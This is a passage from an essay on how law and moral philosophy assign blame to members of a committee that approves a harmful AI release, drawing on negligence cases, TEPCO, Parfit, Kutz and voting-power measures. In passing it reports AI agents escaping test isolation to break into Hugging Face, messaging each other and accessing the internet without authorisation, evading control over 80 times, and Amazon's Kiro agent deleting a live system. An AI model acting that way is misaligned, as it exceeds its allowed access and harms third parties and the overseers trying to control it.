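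Companies sometimes also argue that everyone in the industry has the same problem. When California sued OpenAI over the break-in, a spokesperson replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That argument could help show that OpenAI was no more careless than other labs, but it also makes it hard to call the problem unforeseeable.

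Following common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. In the American case of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Krook describes a similar limit in English law, where professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny.

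### How much must a member have foreseen?

Suppose every member reads an evaluation report before the vote estimating a 2 per cent chance that the model will cause a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people. A, B, C and D approve the release, and the catastrophe happens. Whether they are at fault depends on the standard the offence requires.

| Standard | What the prosecution must prove | A member who read the report and voted yes |
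|---|---|---|
| Intention (England) | The member wanted the deaths or knew they were virtually certain | Not guilty, since 2 per cent is far from certain |
| Conditional intent (Germany) | The member saw that deaths were possible and accepted them | Possibly guilty, unless the member seriously trusted that nobody would die |
| Recklessness | The member knew of the risk and took it unreasonably | Guilty if the benefits did not justify the risk |
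| Gross negligence | The member fell far below the standard of a reasonable person | Possibly guilty, even if the member did not believe the estimate |

The law sets no minimum probability of harm for recklessness. Under the House of Lords' test in *R v G* (2003), a defendant is reckless if he was aware of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances. A surgeon may reasonably perform an operation that has a 2 per cent chance of killing the patient if the patient needs it and consents. The people the model might kill have not consented, and many may never use it. The American Model Penal Code, on which many states base their criminal law, also requires the risk to be substantial. A's lawyer could argue that 2 per cent is too small, and the prosecution could reply that a small chance of killing 1,000 people is a substantial risk.

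The committee's alternatives also matter. On the report's figures, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If another month of safety work would have reduced the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected number would have fallen to 5. The committee then has to explain why releasing a month earlier was worth 15 expected deaths. Krook expects developers to reply that AI's benefits outweigh even serious risks. He is suspicious of developers who claim to predict the benefits accurately but call the harms unpredictable.

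A court must also establish what each member believed. If A read the estimate but sincerely thought the evaluators were wrong, A was not aware of a 2 per cent risk and may not have been reckless. A might still have been negligent, especially if A had no expertise and did not ask the evaluators about the estimate. Messages from the time would be better evidence than A's testimony. If A wrote "let's hope they're wrong", A evidently took the estimate seriously.

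The fault requirement can also differ between parts of an offence, which matters for the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) consider whether a company could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, if its model hacks someone. One provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The lawyers think prosecutors could argue that it was reckless to test such a capable model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world.

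This argument may establish recklessness about the damage, but the provision also requires intentional access. The lawyers cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. A court upheld his conviction in 1991. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its models isolated. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that approving the test amounted to intending the access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act too, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause this kind of harm should be an offence.

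### Do published thresholds prove foresight?

A lab's safety framework describes in advance the kinds of disaster that its models might cause. If A approved a model that OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity, A could hardly claim never to have imagined that the model might attack computer systems. The prosecution would still have to prove that A knew of the rating.

A threshold describes what a model can do, and A may have reasonably believed that the safeguards made an attack very unlikely. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would therefore also need the report on those safeguards. General warnings are even weaker evidence, because a person can fear what AI may eventually do and still reasonably believe that this month's model is safe. Krook, however, treats several chief executives' predictions that AI could end the world as an admission about the risks.

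If a model stays below every threshold, its approvers have some evidence that they acted reasonably. But as Singhal observes, developers set the thresholds themselves and judge which risks are acceptable, which weakens that evidence. A court may decide that a threshold was too high or measured the wrong danger.

More specific warnings are better evidence of foresight. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a paper published in May 2026 had reported that models taking the same hacking test looked for weaknesses outside their assigned target. One model succeeded 210 times, but 90 of those successes did not count because they came through some other weakness. OpenAI staff were among the paper's 16 authors. Attacking the wrong part of a test is much less serious than attacking another company, but it shows that the models did not keep to their instructions.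 According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, California also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of those losses happened before July, anyone who knew about them would struggle to call the break-in extraordinary.

### Avoiding bad news and relying on experts

If fault depends on what members knew, they may avoid finding out about risks, and English law sometimes rewards this. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter, holding that the risk of death must be obvious from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. A member who carelessly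 failed to open the evaluation report might therefore be safer from this charge than one who read it.

The doctrine of wilful blindness prevents people from deliberately exploiting this. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court set two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Suppose B suspects that the report contains an alarming estimate and asks staff to leave all figures out of the summary. B meets both requirements, so a court can treat B as having known the estimate. C, who was too busy to read the report and assumed it was fine, meets neither and is at most negligent.

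Members can usually rely on experts, since few members could repeat the evaluators' work. That reliance is reasonable if the experts are competent, have seen the relevant evidence and have actually answered the question. It becomes less reasonable when members have other reasons for concern. The courts convicted the leather spray directors, who had their chief chemist's reassurance but also knew that customers kept falling ill.

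Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards before they carry it out, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They think a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. It would help a member who weighed the 2 per cent estimate carefully and had good reasons for accepting it. But the same document would prove that the member knew about the risk, so it would be damaging if the reasons were poor.

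### When each member knows only part of the danger

Members may each know a fact that seems harmless alone but would alarm them if they combined what they know. Suppose A knows that the model is good at escaping from restricted computers, B knows that the test computers have a weak point, and C knows that nobody is monitoring the test. None of them knows enough to see that an escape is likely.

An American court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less. The bank had to report withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide up their work and knowledge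 and should not escape liability by doing so.

This doctrine helps a prosecutor convict the company, but not A. The court combined the employees' knowledge because they all worked for the bank, and A does not employ B and C. Co-perpetration does not help the prosecutor convict A either, because A must personally have the required intent. Some courts hesitate to apply the doctrine even to companies. In a civil fraud case in 2010, another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine what innocent employees knew to prove that a company had acted knowingly.

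Krook favours an Australian approach called systems intentionality, under which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A company that released agents without proper testing could be reckless even if no individual was. Krook recommends this approach for cases in which no individual intended or foresaw the harm, so it would not make A any guiltier. He also proposes strict liability for developers whose agents cause risks to whole societies, so that prosecutors would not have to prove fault.

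Before the Hugging Face break-in, knowledge of the warning signs was divided among different people at OpenAI. The company reports that one internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know about the messaging or understand its significance. A prosecutor could attribute what both groups knew to the company more easily than to any individual. An individual might still be at fault for failing to pass on a warning, or for resuming the tests without asking what other teams had seen. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report concerns and who can stop or restart a run. Under such rules, someone who failed to report a warning would find it harder to argue that doing so was somebody else's job.

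### The TEPCO executives and rare disasters

Japanese courts have considered how foreseeable a rare disaster must be before executives can be guilty of failing to prevent it. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Prosecutors charged TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, with professional negligence. World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* put the number of deaths at 44, mostly sick and elderly evacuees.

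The executives had received a warning. In 2002 a government research body estimated a 20 per cent chance of a large tsunami earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008 TEPCO staff used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood about 10 metres above sea level. Muto asked for an outside study of the method, and the plant kept running while engineers discussed it.

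In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to require such a drastic step. The Tokyo High Court agreed. Newsday reported that in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto, finding that a tsunami of that size had been unforeseeable. The case against Katsumata had ended with his death. Arab News (2025) described the trial of the three as the only criminal trial to arise from the accident.

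The risk in the warning was similar to the 2 per cent estimate in the committee's report. If the risk was constant, a 20 per cent chance over 30 years amounts to about 2 per cent over the 33 months between Muto's briefing in June 2008 and the tsunami. For any one section of the trench, the assessment gave a lower figure of about 6 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent over those 33 months. The courts doubted the assessment itself, partly because other experts and public bodies had not adopted it, but they did not hold that such percentages are too low to matter.

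A release committee could make the same argument if evaluators disagreed about the 2 per cent estimate or had used an untested method. The defence is realistic because nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented AI disaster against past cases. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the danger had already appeared in tests.

In a civil suit by shareholders, however, the Tokyo District Court ruled in 2022 that Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president, Masataka Shimizu, owed TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. It considered the assessment reliable and found that making important buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that the four had put off decisions instead of taking the required measures. An appeal court overturned the ruling in June 2025, again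 finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

The two district court rulings differed partly over what the executives should have done. A company may have to fit watertight doors in response to a weaker warning than would require it to shut down a power station. Delaying a new model is usually more like fitting the doors, since customers can keep using the old one. TEPCO also kept running the plant while it waited for the outside study, so the public bore the risk of the delay. A release committee that asks for another study can postpone the launch until it has the results.

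The same applies to internal tests, which a lab can postpone or run with more safeguards. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The TEPCO executives had a disputed forecast of something that had not yet happened to their plant, but anyone who now approves a similar test has a detailed account of what went wrong last time.

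## Is anyone morally to blame if no one made a difference?

A court that acquits A has decided only that the prosecution failed to prove a crime. The families of the dead users may still ask whether A did wrong and how much blame A deserves, and they need not use the court's test of causation or standard of proof. But A can offer them the same defense, that the motion would have passed anyway and so voting no could not have saved anyone.

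### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Writers on political ethics had usually imagined a lone leader agonising over a dilemma, and Thompson criticised this picture in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) for hiding how modern governments work.

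People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, writes that often a leader then "takes responsibility" and suffers few consequences, and the search for other responsible people stops. If a lab's chief executive apologised for a harmful release, the public might never learn which adviser had dismissed a warning.

Blame can also fall on someone much more junior. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, report that Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but nobody had extended that rule to AI agents. Calling the outage a user error leaves out the people who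 decided what the rule should cover.

Thompson also opposes blaming only the group, though he accepts that organisations can be responsible. If the group alone is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. E, who objected, would then be in the same position as A. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, points out that people usually think better of someone who objected. Blaming the group also still burdens individuals, since its members bear much of any penalty and particular people have to carry out any reforms.

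The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this choice weakened its recommendations, because a reader who learns that "information was not shared" cannot tell whose job needs to change. He wants investigators to establish who did what even if they don't plan to punish anyone. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch has a similar gap because it doesn't name who made the decisions.

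Thompson (2017) applies two ordinary conditions in *Designing Responsibility*. People are responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He calls the plea that the outcome would have happened anyway "the excuse from alternative cause". If one person may use it, so may everyone else involved, and nobody is left to blame. He therefore follows Hart and Honoré in counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act.

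That rule suits a firing squad better than a committee, because a single bullet can kill but a motion needs several votes to pass. To show that A's vote contributed, we must set aside only the votes beyond those needed to pass the motion, as in the NESS test. Thompson's warning that nobody would be left to blame is also less decisive than it looks, because someone who believes that groups sometimes do harm for which no individual is to blame will accept that result.

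### Later versions of the problem

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, summarise the four levels at which she found the problem:

- No one person at a software company makes all the development decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write different parts of a system.
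- Programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable.
- A fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

Machine learning involves more people. One group may choose the data, another may train and compare models, and a third may monitor the chosen model in use. All of them may be building on another company's model. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing the resulting harms is a technical challenge that people can meet.

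In *Public Accountability*, the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens (2005) describes an organisation's conduct as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". New committee members follow habits whose origins they do not know, and often leave before anyone can see whether their own ideas worked. Bovens distinguishes four ways to assign responsibility in such cases: to the organisation, to the person at the top, to every member equally, or to each person for their own contribution. Courts often choose the organisation because they then don't have to work out who did what. But Bovens warns that sanctions on the organisation may come too late or hit the innocent as well as the guilty.

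Nissenbaum and Bovens mostly ask how to find out who contributed. Better records would help with that, but they would not answer A, since everyone knows how A voted. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors come closer to A's case. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they use the term "problem of many hands" only for situations in which it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible. Other philosophers call this a responsibility void.

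Van de Poel and his co-authors also separate five senses of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern the past, while obligation and virtue concern the future. Someone may be responsible in one sense even if nobody is responsible in another. For example, someone may have an obligation to withdraw the model even if nobody deserves blame for its release.

### Parfit on acts that harm together

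In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the reasoning behind A's plea. In one of his examples, X and Y shoot a person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Because Y also shoots, X's shot makes the victim no worse off, and the same is true of Y's. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

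Parfit needed a way to decide who belongs to the group that together harmed the victim. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did not harm anyone. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In this case, that group is X and Y.

In a 4–1 vote, there is no single smallest group that could have stopped the release, because any two of the four supporters could have done so by switching sides. One can repair Parfit's rule to include everyone in at least one such pair: A, B, C and D, but not E. Under the repaired rule, A took part in harming the users even though A's vote alone made no difference.

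In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one button makes, but together the torturers cause agony. A vote is different because it either changes the whole decision or changes nothing. Parfit's principle covers both cases because it does not depend on how much each act adds.

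The principle also seems right for people who fail to act. In an example from *Being implicated*, an earthquake traps a man under a beam, and three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his cries. Two of them could have moved the beam. The third could neither have moved it nor fetched help. All three walk on because the site looks dirty and the weather is unpleasant, and the man dies. It seems fitting to be indignant with each of them about his death, not only about their indifference. Yet nobody can say of any one passer-by that the man died because that person did not care enough.

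The passers-by's shared lack of concern for the man explains his death. A committee whose five members all ignore reports of harm is in much the same position. One member's proposal might not have led to a rollback, but each member helped to make sure that there was none.

That explanation does not apply to a member who carefully studied the evidence and honestly misjudged it. Belonging to a group that together causes harm is not enough for blame, since a person may have had no reason to expect the harm. Parfit wanted people to ask, before acting, whether their act would be one of a set that together harms others. To answer that, A had to find out whether the model was dangerous. The fact that three colleagues also approved it does not excuse A from finding out.

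### Kutz on taking part in a shared project

Kutz, who argues that a criminal accomplice need not have caused the crime, sets out a broader moral theory in his book *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for the harm the group causes, even if their own contribution made no difference. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden. Any one airman could have stayed home without saving the city, but each meant to do his part in the raid.

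This connects A more closely with the deaths than Parfit's principle does. Under Parfit's principle, an observer can put people into a set after the event, but A knew about the committee's project and meant to advance it. Kutz's theory is harder to apply to the passers-by, who had no common project. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that in such random collections each individual is responsible for failing to contribute, and there is no further group to hold responsible. Someone who tried to organise a rescue would not belong to the collection.

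How Kutz's theory applies to E depends on how one describes the project. If the members' project was to release this model, E took no part in it. If it was to decide on releases by majority vote and accept the result, E took part as fully as A did. The narrower description seems fairer, because people can agree to a procedure without joining in every decision it produces. Den Hartogh argues this about members of companies in *Collective Criminal Responsibility*. In his view, people can be responsible for what others do only if they control it, at least indirectly.

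Accidents raise a further difficulty. The airmen meant to bomb a city, while A meant to release a useful product. If taking part were enough for blame, A and the engineer who put the model online would both be to blame for deaths that nobody could have expected. Kutz can reply that accountability does not always call for the same response. For example, a family might reasonably expect an apology from someone a court should not punish.

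In the harsh interrogations case, Kutz thinks courts should be able to convict the officials who decided on the abuse. He finds the legal position of the government lawyers who defended it less clear, but still regards them as morally "tainted". A's case is closer to that of the officials, because A voted on the decision itself. A's participation determines what A must answer for, but how much blame A deserves depends on what A knew and how carefully A considered the decision.

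### The expected effect of a vote

Parfit and Kutz both deny that A's vote must have made a difference for A to be blameworthy. Another answer is to keep that requirement but judge the vote before the count, when A does not yet know whether it will make a difference.

Suppose A thinks that each of the other four members will vote yes with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. A's vote decides the outcome only if they split two against two. There are six ways to choose the two yes-voters, so the probability is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0486, or about 4.9 per cent. If the release would cause ten more deaths than it prevented, A's yes-vote would cause 0.0486 × 10, or about 0.5, net deaths in expectation, which outweighs the benefit of avoiding an awkward meeting.

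Parfit thought that people often go wrong by ignoring small chances. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected number of deaths as killing one person for certain. Members of a release committee may face risks of roughly this kind, since any one member's vote is unlikely to change the outcome but the harm could be very large.

A's small chance of being pivotal reduces the expected benefits of a yes-vote in the same proportion as the expected harms, so it cannot turn a bad release into a good one. It matters only when A weighs the harm against a consequence of A's own vote that doesn't depend on how the others vote, such as colleagues' annoyance at a dissenter. If each colleague's probability of voting yes rises to 0.99, A's chance of being pivotal falls to about 0.06 per cent. The expected loss from voting yes is then about 0.006 lives, which only a great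 deal of annoyance could outweigh.

But on this calculation, the more reckless A's colleagues are, the weaker A's reason to oppose them, because A's vote is less likely to matter. If A is certain that B, C and D will vote yes, the expected effect of A's vote is zero. Most people would think it was still wrong for A to approve a dangerous model.

The assumption that members vote independently is also doubtful, since they read the same reports and listen to each other. If the other four always vote together, they never split two against two, so A's vote never decides the outcome. A might still change the decision by persuading one of them before the vote. A full estimate of A's influence would therefore include everything A could have done, such as asking for another test or showing the others a warning they had missed.

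In one respect, the expected effect of a vote is a better guide to blame than its actual effect. Suppose the final count is 4–1 instead of 3–2 only because D changed sides at the last moment. A made the same choice on the same evidence either way, and D's change of mind does not make that choice any better. Judged by the effect expected before the vote, A is equally to blame in both cases.

The estimate also supports the same verdict on A if the model turns out to be harmless. In that case, A took an unjustified risk with other people's lives and was lucky. A may deserve as much criticism as if people had died, but nobody can blame A for deaths that did not happen. The estimate can therefore show how bad A's choice was, but connecting A with actual deaths requires something else, such as causation under the NESS test, Parfit's principle or Kutz's principle.

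### Can a group reach a decision that its members reject?

In the five-member example, four people wanted the release, but a committee can also approve a model that most of its members think it should reject. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, uses cases of this kind to argue that a group can be responsible in its own right.

Suppose a smaller committee has three members, F, G and H. Its rules permit a release only if the risk is low and the safeguards hold.

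| Member | Is the risk low? | Do the safeguards hold? | Should the lab release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G | Yes | No | No |
| H | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each member's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a release while a majority rejects the release itself. If the committee votes directly on the release, it rejects the model but cannot cite either condition as the reason. If it votes on the conditions and then applies its rule, it approves a model that two of its three members would have rejected.

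With a third condition, a committee can approve a release that every member opposes. Suppose the lab must also be able to withdraw the model quickly. F doubts only that the lab can do this, G doubts only the safeguards, and H doubts only the risk estimate. Each condition passes by two votes to one, although all three members oppose the release. Den Hartogh discusses an example of Pettit's with the same structure, in which a company's employees vote on whether to accept a pay cut.

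List and Pettit do not think a group can avoid the problem by always following the majority. A group that makes plans and gives reasons for them has to keep its judgements consistent, and majority judgements are sometimes inconsistent. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that satisfies a few modest democratic conditions can guarantee consistent judgements. A group may therefore have to adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can form its own view of a choice, understand what is at stake and control what it does, and that it is therefore fit to be held responsible.

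The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) contrasts collective responsibility with personal responsibility, which depends on the free will of individuals. Pettit gives a practical reason for holding groups responsible. If groups could do harm that nobody had to answer for, people would have an incentive to organise into groups to escape blame.

Den Hartogh accepts for the sake of argument that groups can be agents but denies that courts should punish them as such. His example is the company that owned the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank, killing about 200 people. If a court punishes the company, the burden falls on shareholders, employees or customers. If those people deserve it, the court could have held them responsible individually, so blaming the company was redundant. If they do not, punishing the company is unfair to them.

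One reply is that shareholders should pay when a company behaves badly because they profit when it behaves well. Den Hartogh accepts this as a reason to make them pay compensation, but he thinks that using it to justify punishment turns the penalty into another business cost and removes any expression of blame. He would instead place a legal duty on those best able to change the company's procedures, and hold them responsible if they fail to change them.

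Den Hartogh's dilemma is a good reason not to punish F, G and H merely for being members. It is a weaker reason not to say that their committee acted wrongly. Public criticism of the committee's reasoning might embarrass its members, but it need not imply that each of them reasoned badly. Den Hartogh thinks his argument also applies to blame, and it does if blame always has to burden someone.

### Does this leave a responsibility void?

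Pettit believes that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, which he calls a "problem of no hands". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) consider such conclusions to be drawn too quickly. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, the person's action was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

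A meets these conditions. A's vote was a cause, and A could have avoided contributing by voting no, even though this would not have stopped the release. The conditions do not require that A could have saved the victims. The five-member example therefore leaves no responsibility void, provided A had reason to think the release was wrong.

F, G and H are harder to judge. In the table, each condition passed by only two votes to one, so there were no surplus votes. If G had denied that the risk was low, the committee could not have approved the model. G's vote was therefore pivotal, and so was H's on safeguards. Neither can plead, as A does, that their vote made no difference. Philosophers use this example to show that no member is responsible, even though every member in it made a difference.

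G has a different defence. G sincerely believed that the risk was low, and could have stopped the release by voting against that belief. Blaming G for an honest answer seems unfair. But G may have been able to point out that the committee was about to approve a model that most of its members opposed. If G saw this and said nothing, G is partly to blame for the release. If the members answered on separate forms and never saw the combined result, G may have had no reasonable opportunity to object.

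In a later article, *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees accepted that committee decisions can leave nobody responsible, for causal, normative or epistemic reasons. Hein Duijf argued in 2018 that such voids can arise among people who cooperate but not among people who compete. For example, two committee members might both intend to have a harmful model withdrawn, and each might reasonably believe that the other had agreed to call the engineers. Neither calls, so the model stays online.

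A responsibility void may also arise when each member knows only part of the danger and has a good reason not to ask what the others know. Someone may still be to blame for the way the committee works. Den Hartogh argues that if no official has the power to monitor a danger, the people who set up the organisation may be negligent, especially if they knew about the gap. Thompson likewise wants people to answer for failing to correct faulty structures. But he warns that the search for a designer can raise the problem of many hands again, since an organisation's structure often results from many people's decisions over many years. Some have left, and others knew about a fault but lacked the power to correct it.

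A real responsibility void therefore exists only if every member, and everyone who could have improved the procedure, has an excuse of their own beyond the surplus of votes. Responsibility may also be fragmented, with different people responsible for different parts of the result. F might be responsible for a careless judgement about safeguards, and the chair for failing to notice the contradiction, without either being responsible for everything that led to the deaths.

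Thompson recommends describing outcomes precisely for this reason. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage, but possible to find the person who skipped a safety check. An investigator could similarly ask who decided to release a model without testing it for sycophancy. Asking this narrower question makes it easier to find someone responsible, but to hold that person responsible for a death as well, the investigator would still have to show that the missing test contributed to it.

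*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap many philosophers attribute to AI is really either the problem of many hands or the problem of whether collectives can be responsible. If that is right, an investigator who cannot blame the model should still look for the people who approved it and consider whether their group was at fault.

### Can responsibility be divided into shares?

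If A, B, C and D are all responsible, one might try to give each of them a percentage. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of this kind in 2004. On their measure, A's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make A's vote pivotal.

At 3–2, A's vote is already pivotal, so k is 0 and A's degree of responsibility is 1. At 4–1, one other supporter must switch first, so the degree is 1/2. At 5–0, two must switch, so it is 1/3. The measure improves on the but-for test, under which A's responsibility would drop from full to none when D joined the majority.

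The yes-voters' degrees add up to 3 in a 3–2 vote, 2 in a 4–1 vote and about 1.67 in a 5–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also don't measure blame, because if they did, members could reduce their own blame by recruiting others. Suppose that A, B and C are ready to approve the release, and A then persuades D to join them. A's degree falls from 1 to 1/2, although A has done more than before to make the release certain.

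Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which takes account of what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. If each of the other four votes yes with probability 0.9, the result for a yes-vote by A is:

(0.0486 × 1) + (0.2916 × 1/2) + (0.6561 × 1/3) ≈ 0.41

The three terms cover the cases in which two, three or four of the others vote yes. The result is more than eight times A's chance of being pivotal, because A gets some responsibility even when there are surplus votes. But it is still not blame in the ordinary sense, because it would be 0.41 both for a member who had carefully checked that the model was safe and for one who knew that it was dangerous, as long as both made the same prediction about their colleagues.

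Voting power is another possible basis for shares. The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a measure of it in 1965, when he criticised a county board in New York State whose members had different numbers of votes. One member had 21 of the 115 votes but could never affect a decision, because any two of the three members with the most votes formed a majority, and no majority was possible without two of them. Banzhaf's measure counts how often a member's vote would change the outcome if every combination of the other members' votes were equally likely.

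On a five-member committee that needs three yes-votes to approve a release, each member is pivotal in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four members' votes. If A chairs the committee and has a veto, a release needs three yes-votes including A's. A is then pivotal whenever at least two of the others vote yes, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 combinations. B is pivotal only if A and exactly one of C, D and E vote yes, which happens in 3 combinations. C, D and E are also pivotal in 3 combinations each.

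If this committee approves a release by four votes to one, with E against, the two measures give these results:

| Member | Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | Banzhaf's measure of power |
|---|---|---|
| A, chair, voted yes | 1 | 11/16 |
| B, C and D, voted yes | 1/2 each | 3/16 each |
| E, voted no | 0 | 3/16 |

Banzhaf's measure is the same for E as for B because it depends on the voting rule, not on how anyone voted. Neither measure reflects why members voted the way they did. If B had falsified the test results and A had reasonably relied on them, A would have the larger number in both columns, but B would deserve more blame.

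Power still matters to blame because it affects what people can reasonably expect of someone. A chair who can stop any release should probably read the evaluation report more closely than a member whose vote rarely matters. If the chair doesn't read it, the extra blame comes from neglecting that duty, and it can't be calculated by dividing 11 by 3.

Thompson similarly distinguishes causing an outcome from deserving blame for it. He uses causation only to decide whether someone can be responsible at all, and judges how responsible they are by how far ignorance or pressure limited their choices. An oil company executive who neglected a duty may be one of the most important people to blame for a disaster, even if the workers on the rig contributed more to it.

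Thompson also observes that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm may seem much greater than the individual faults put together. The same mismatch can occur when someone acts alone. A driver who glances at a phone may cause no harm or may kill a family. The mismatch does not by itself show that some blame is missing or that it must belong to the group.

Compensation has to be divided, because a family should be compensated for its full loss only once. *Taxing Meat*, which concerns people whose eating habits contribute to antibiotic resistance, proposes that members of a responsible group should each bear a fair share of the burden, even if nobody could notice the effect of one person's contribution to the harm. A, B, C and D might each pay a quarter of what they together owe a victim's family, and if A paid more, the other three would owe less. Blame is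 not divided this way, so proving that A deserves a great deal of it does not reduce B's.

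## Which laws reach individual decision-makers, and have they been used?

A criminal court would again have to decide what A's vote contributed before it could assign A a share of responsibility for the deaths. Some laws avoid this question by holding people liable because their position gave them the power to prevent a breach, or because they agreed to a decision, regardless of how many others agreed. American judges have imprisoned two egg producers because of their positions, and British law makes it a crime for a senior banker to agree to a decision that ruins the bank. The main AI laws contain nothing similar, so people who want to take legal action against a lab's executives have had to rely on older law.

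### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law can punish an executive for a company's offence without proof that the executive intended it or knew about it. The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs and sold them under its own label, and some of what it shipped was mislabelled or too weak. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although he had taken no personal part in the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It read the statute as covering everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal transaction, and left juries to decide who had such a share.

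In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court explained that the prosecution must prove the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors twice found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The Court upheld his conviction even though he had asked a colleague about the problem, heard that the local manager was dealing with it, and thought there was nothing more useful he could do.

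A defendant can reply that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. Once he offers evidence of this, the prosecution has to disprove it. The chief executive of OpenAI could hardly use this defence, because he can refuse any release, but A could use it to renew the plea, since voting no would not have stopped the release. The prosecution would answer that A could have warned the chief executive or asked for more tests, and that officers are expected by law to use all the authority they have. How the defence applies to a vote that the majority did not need is unsettled.

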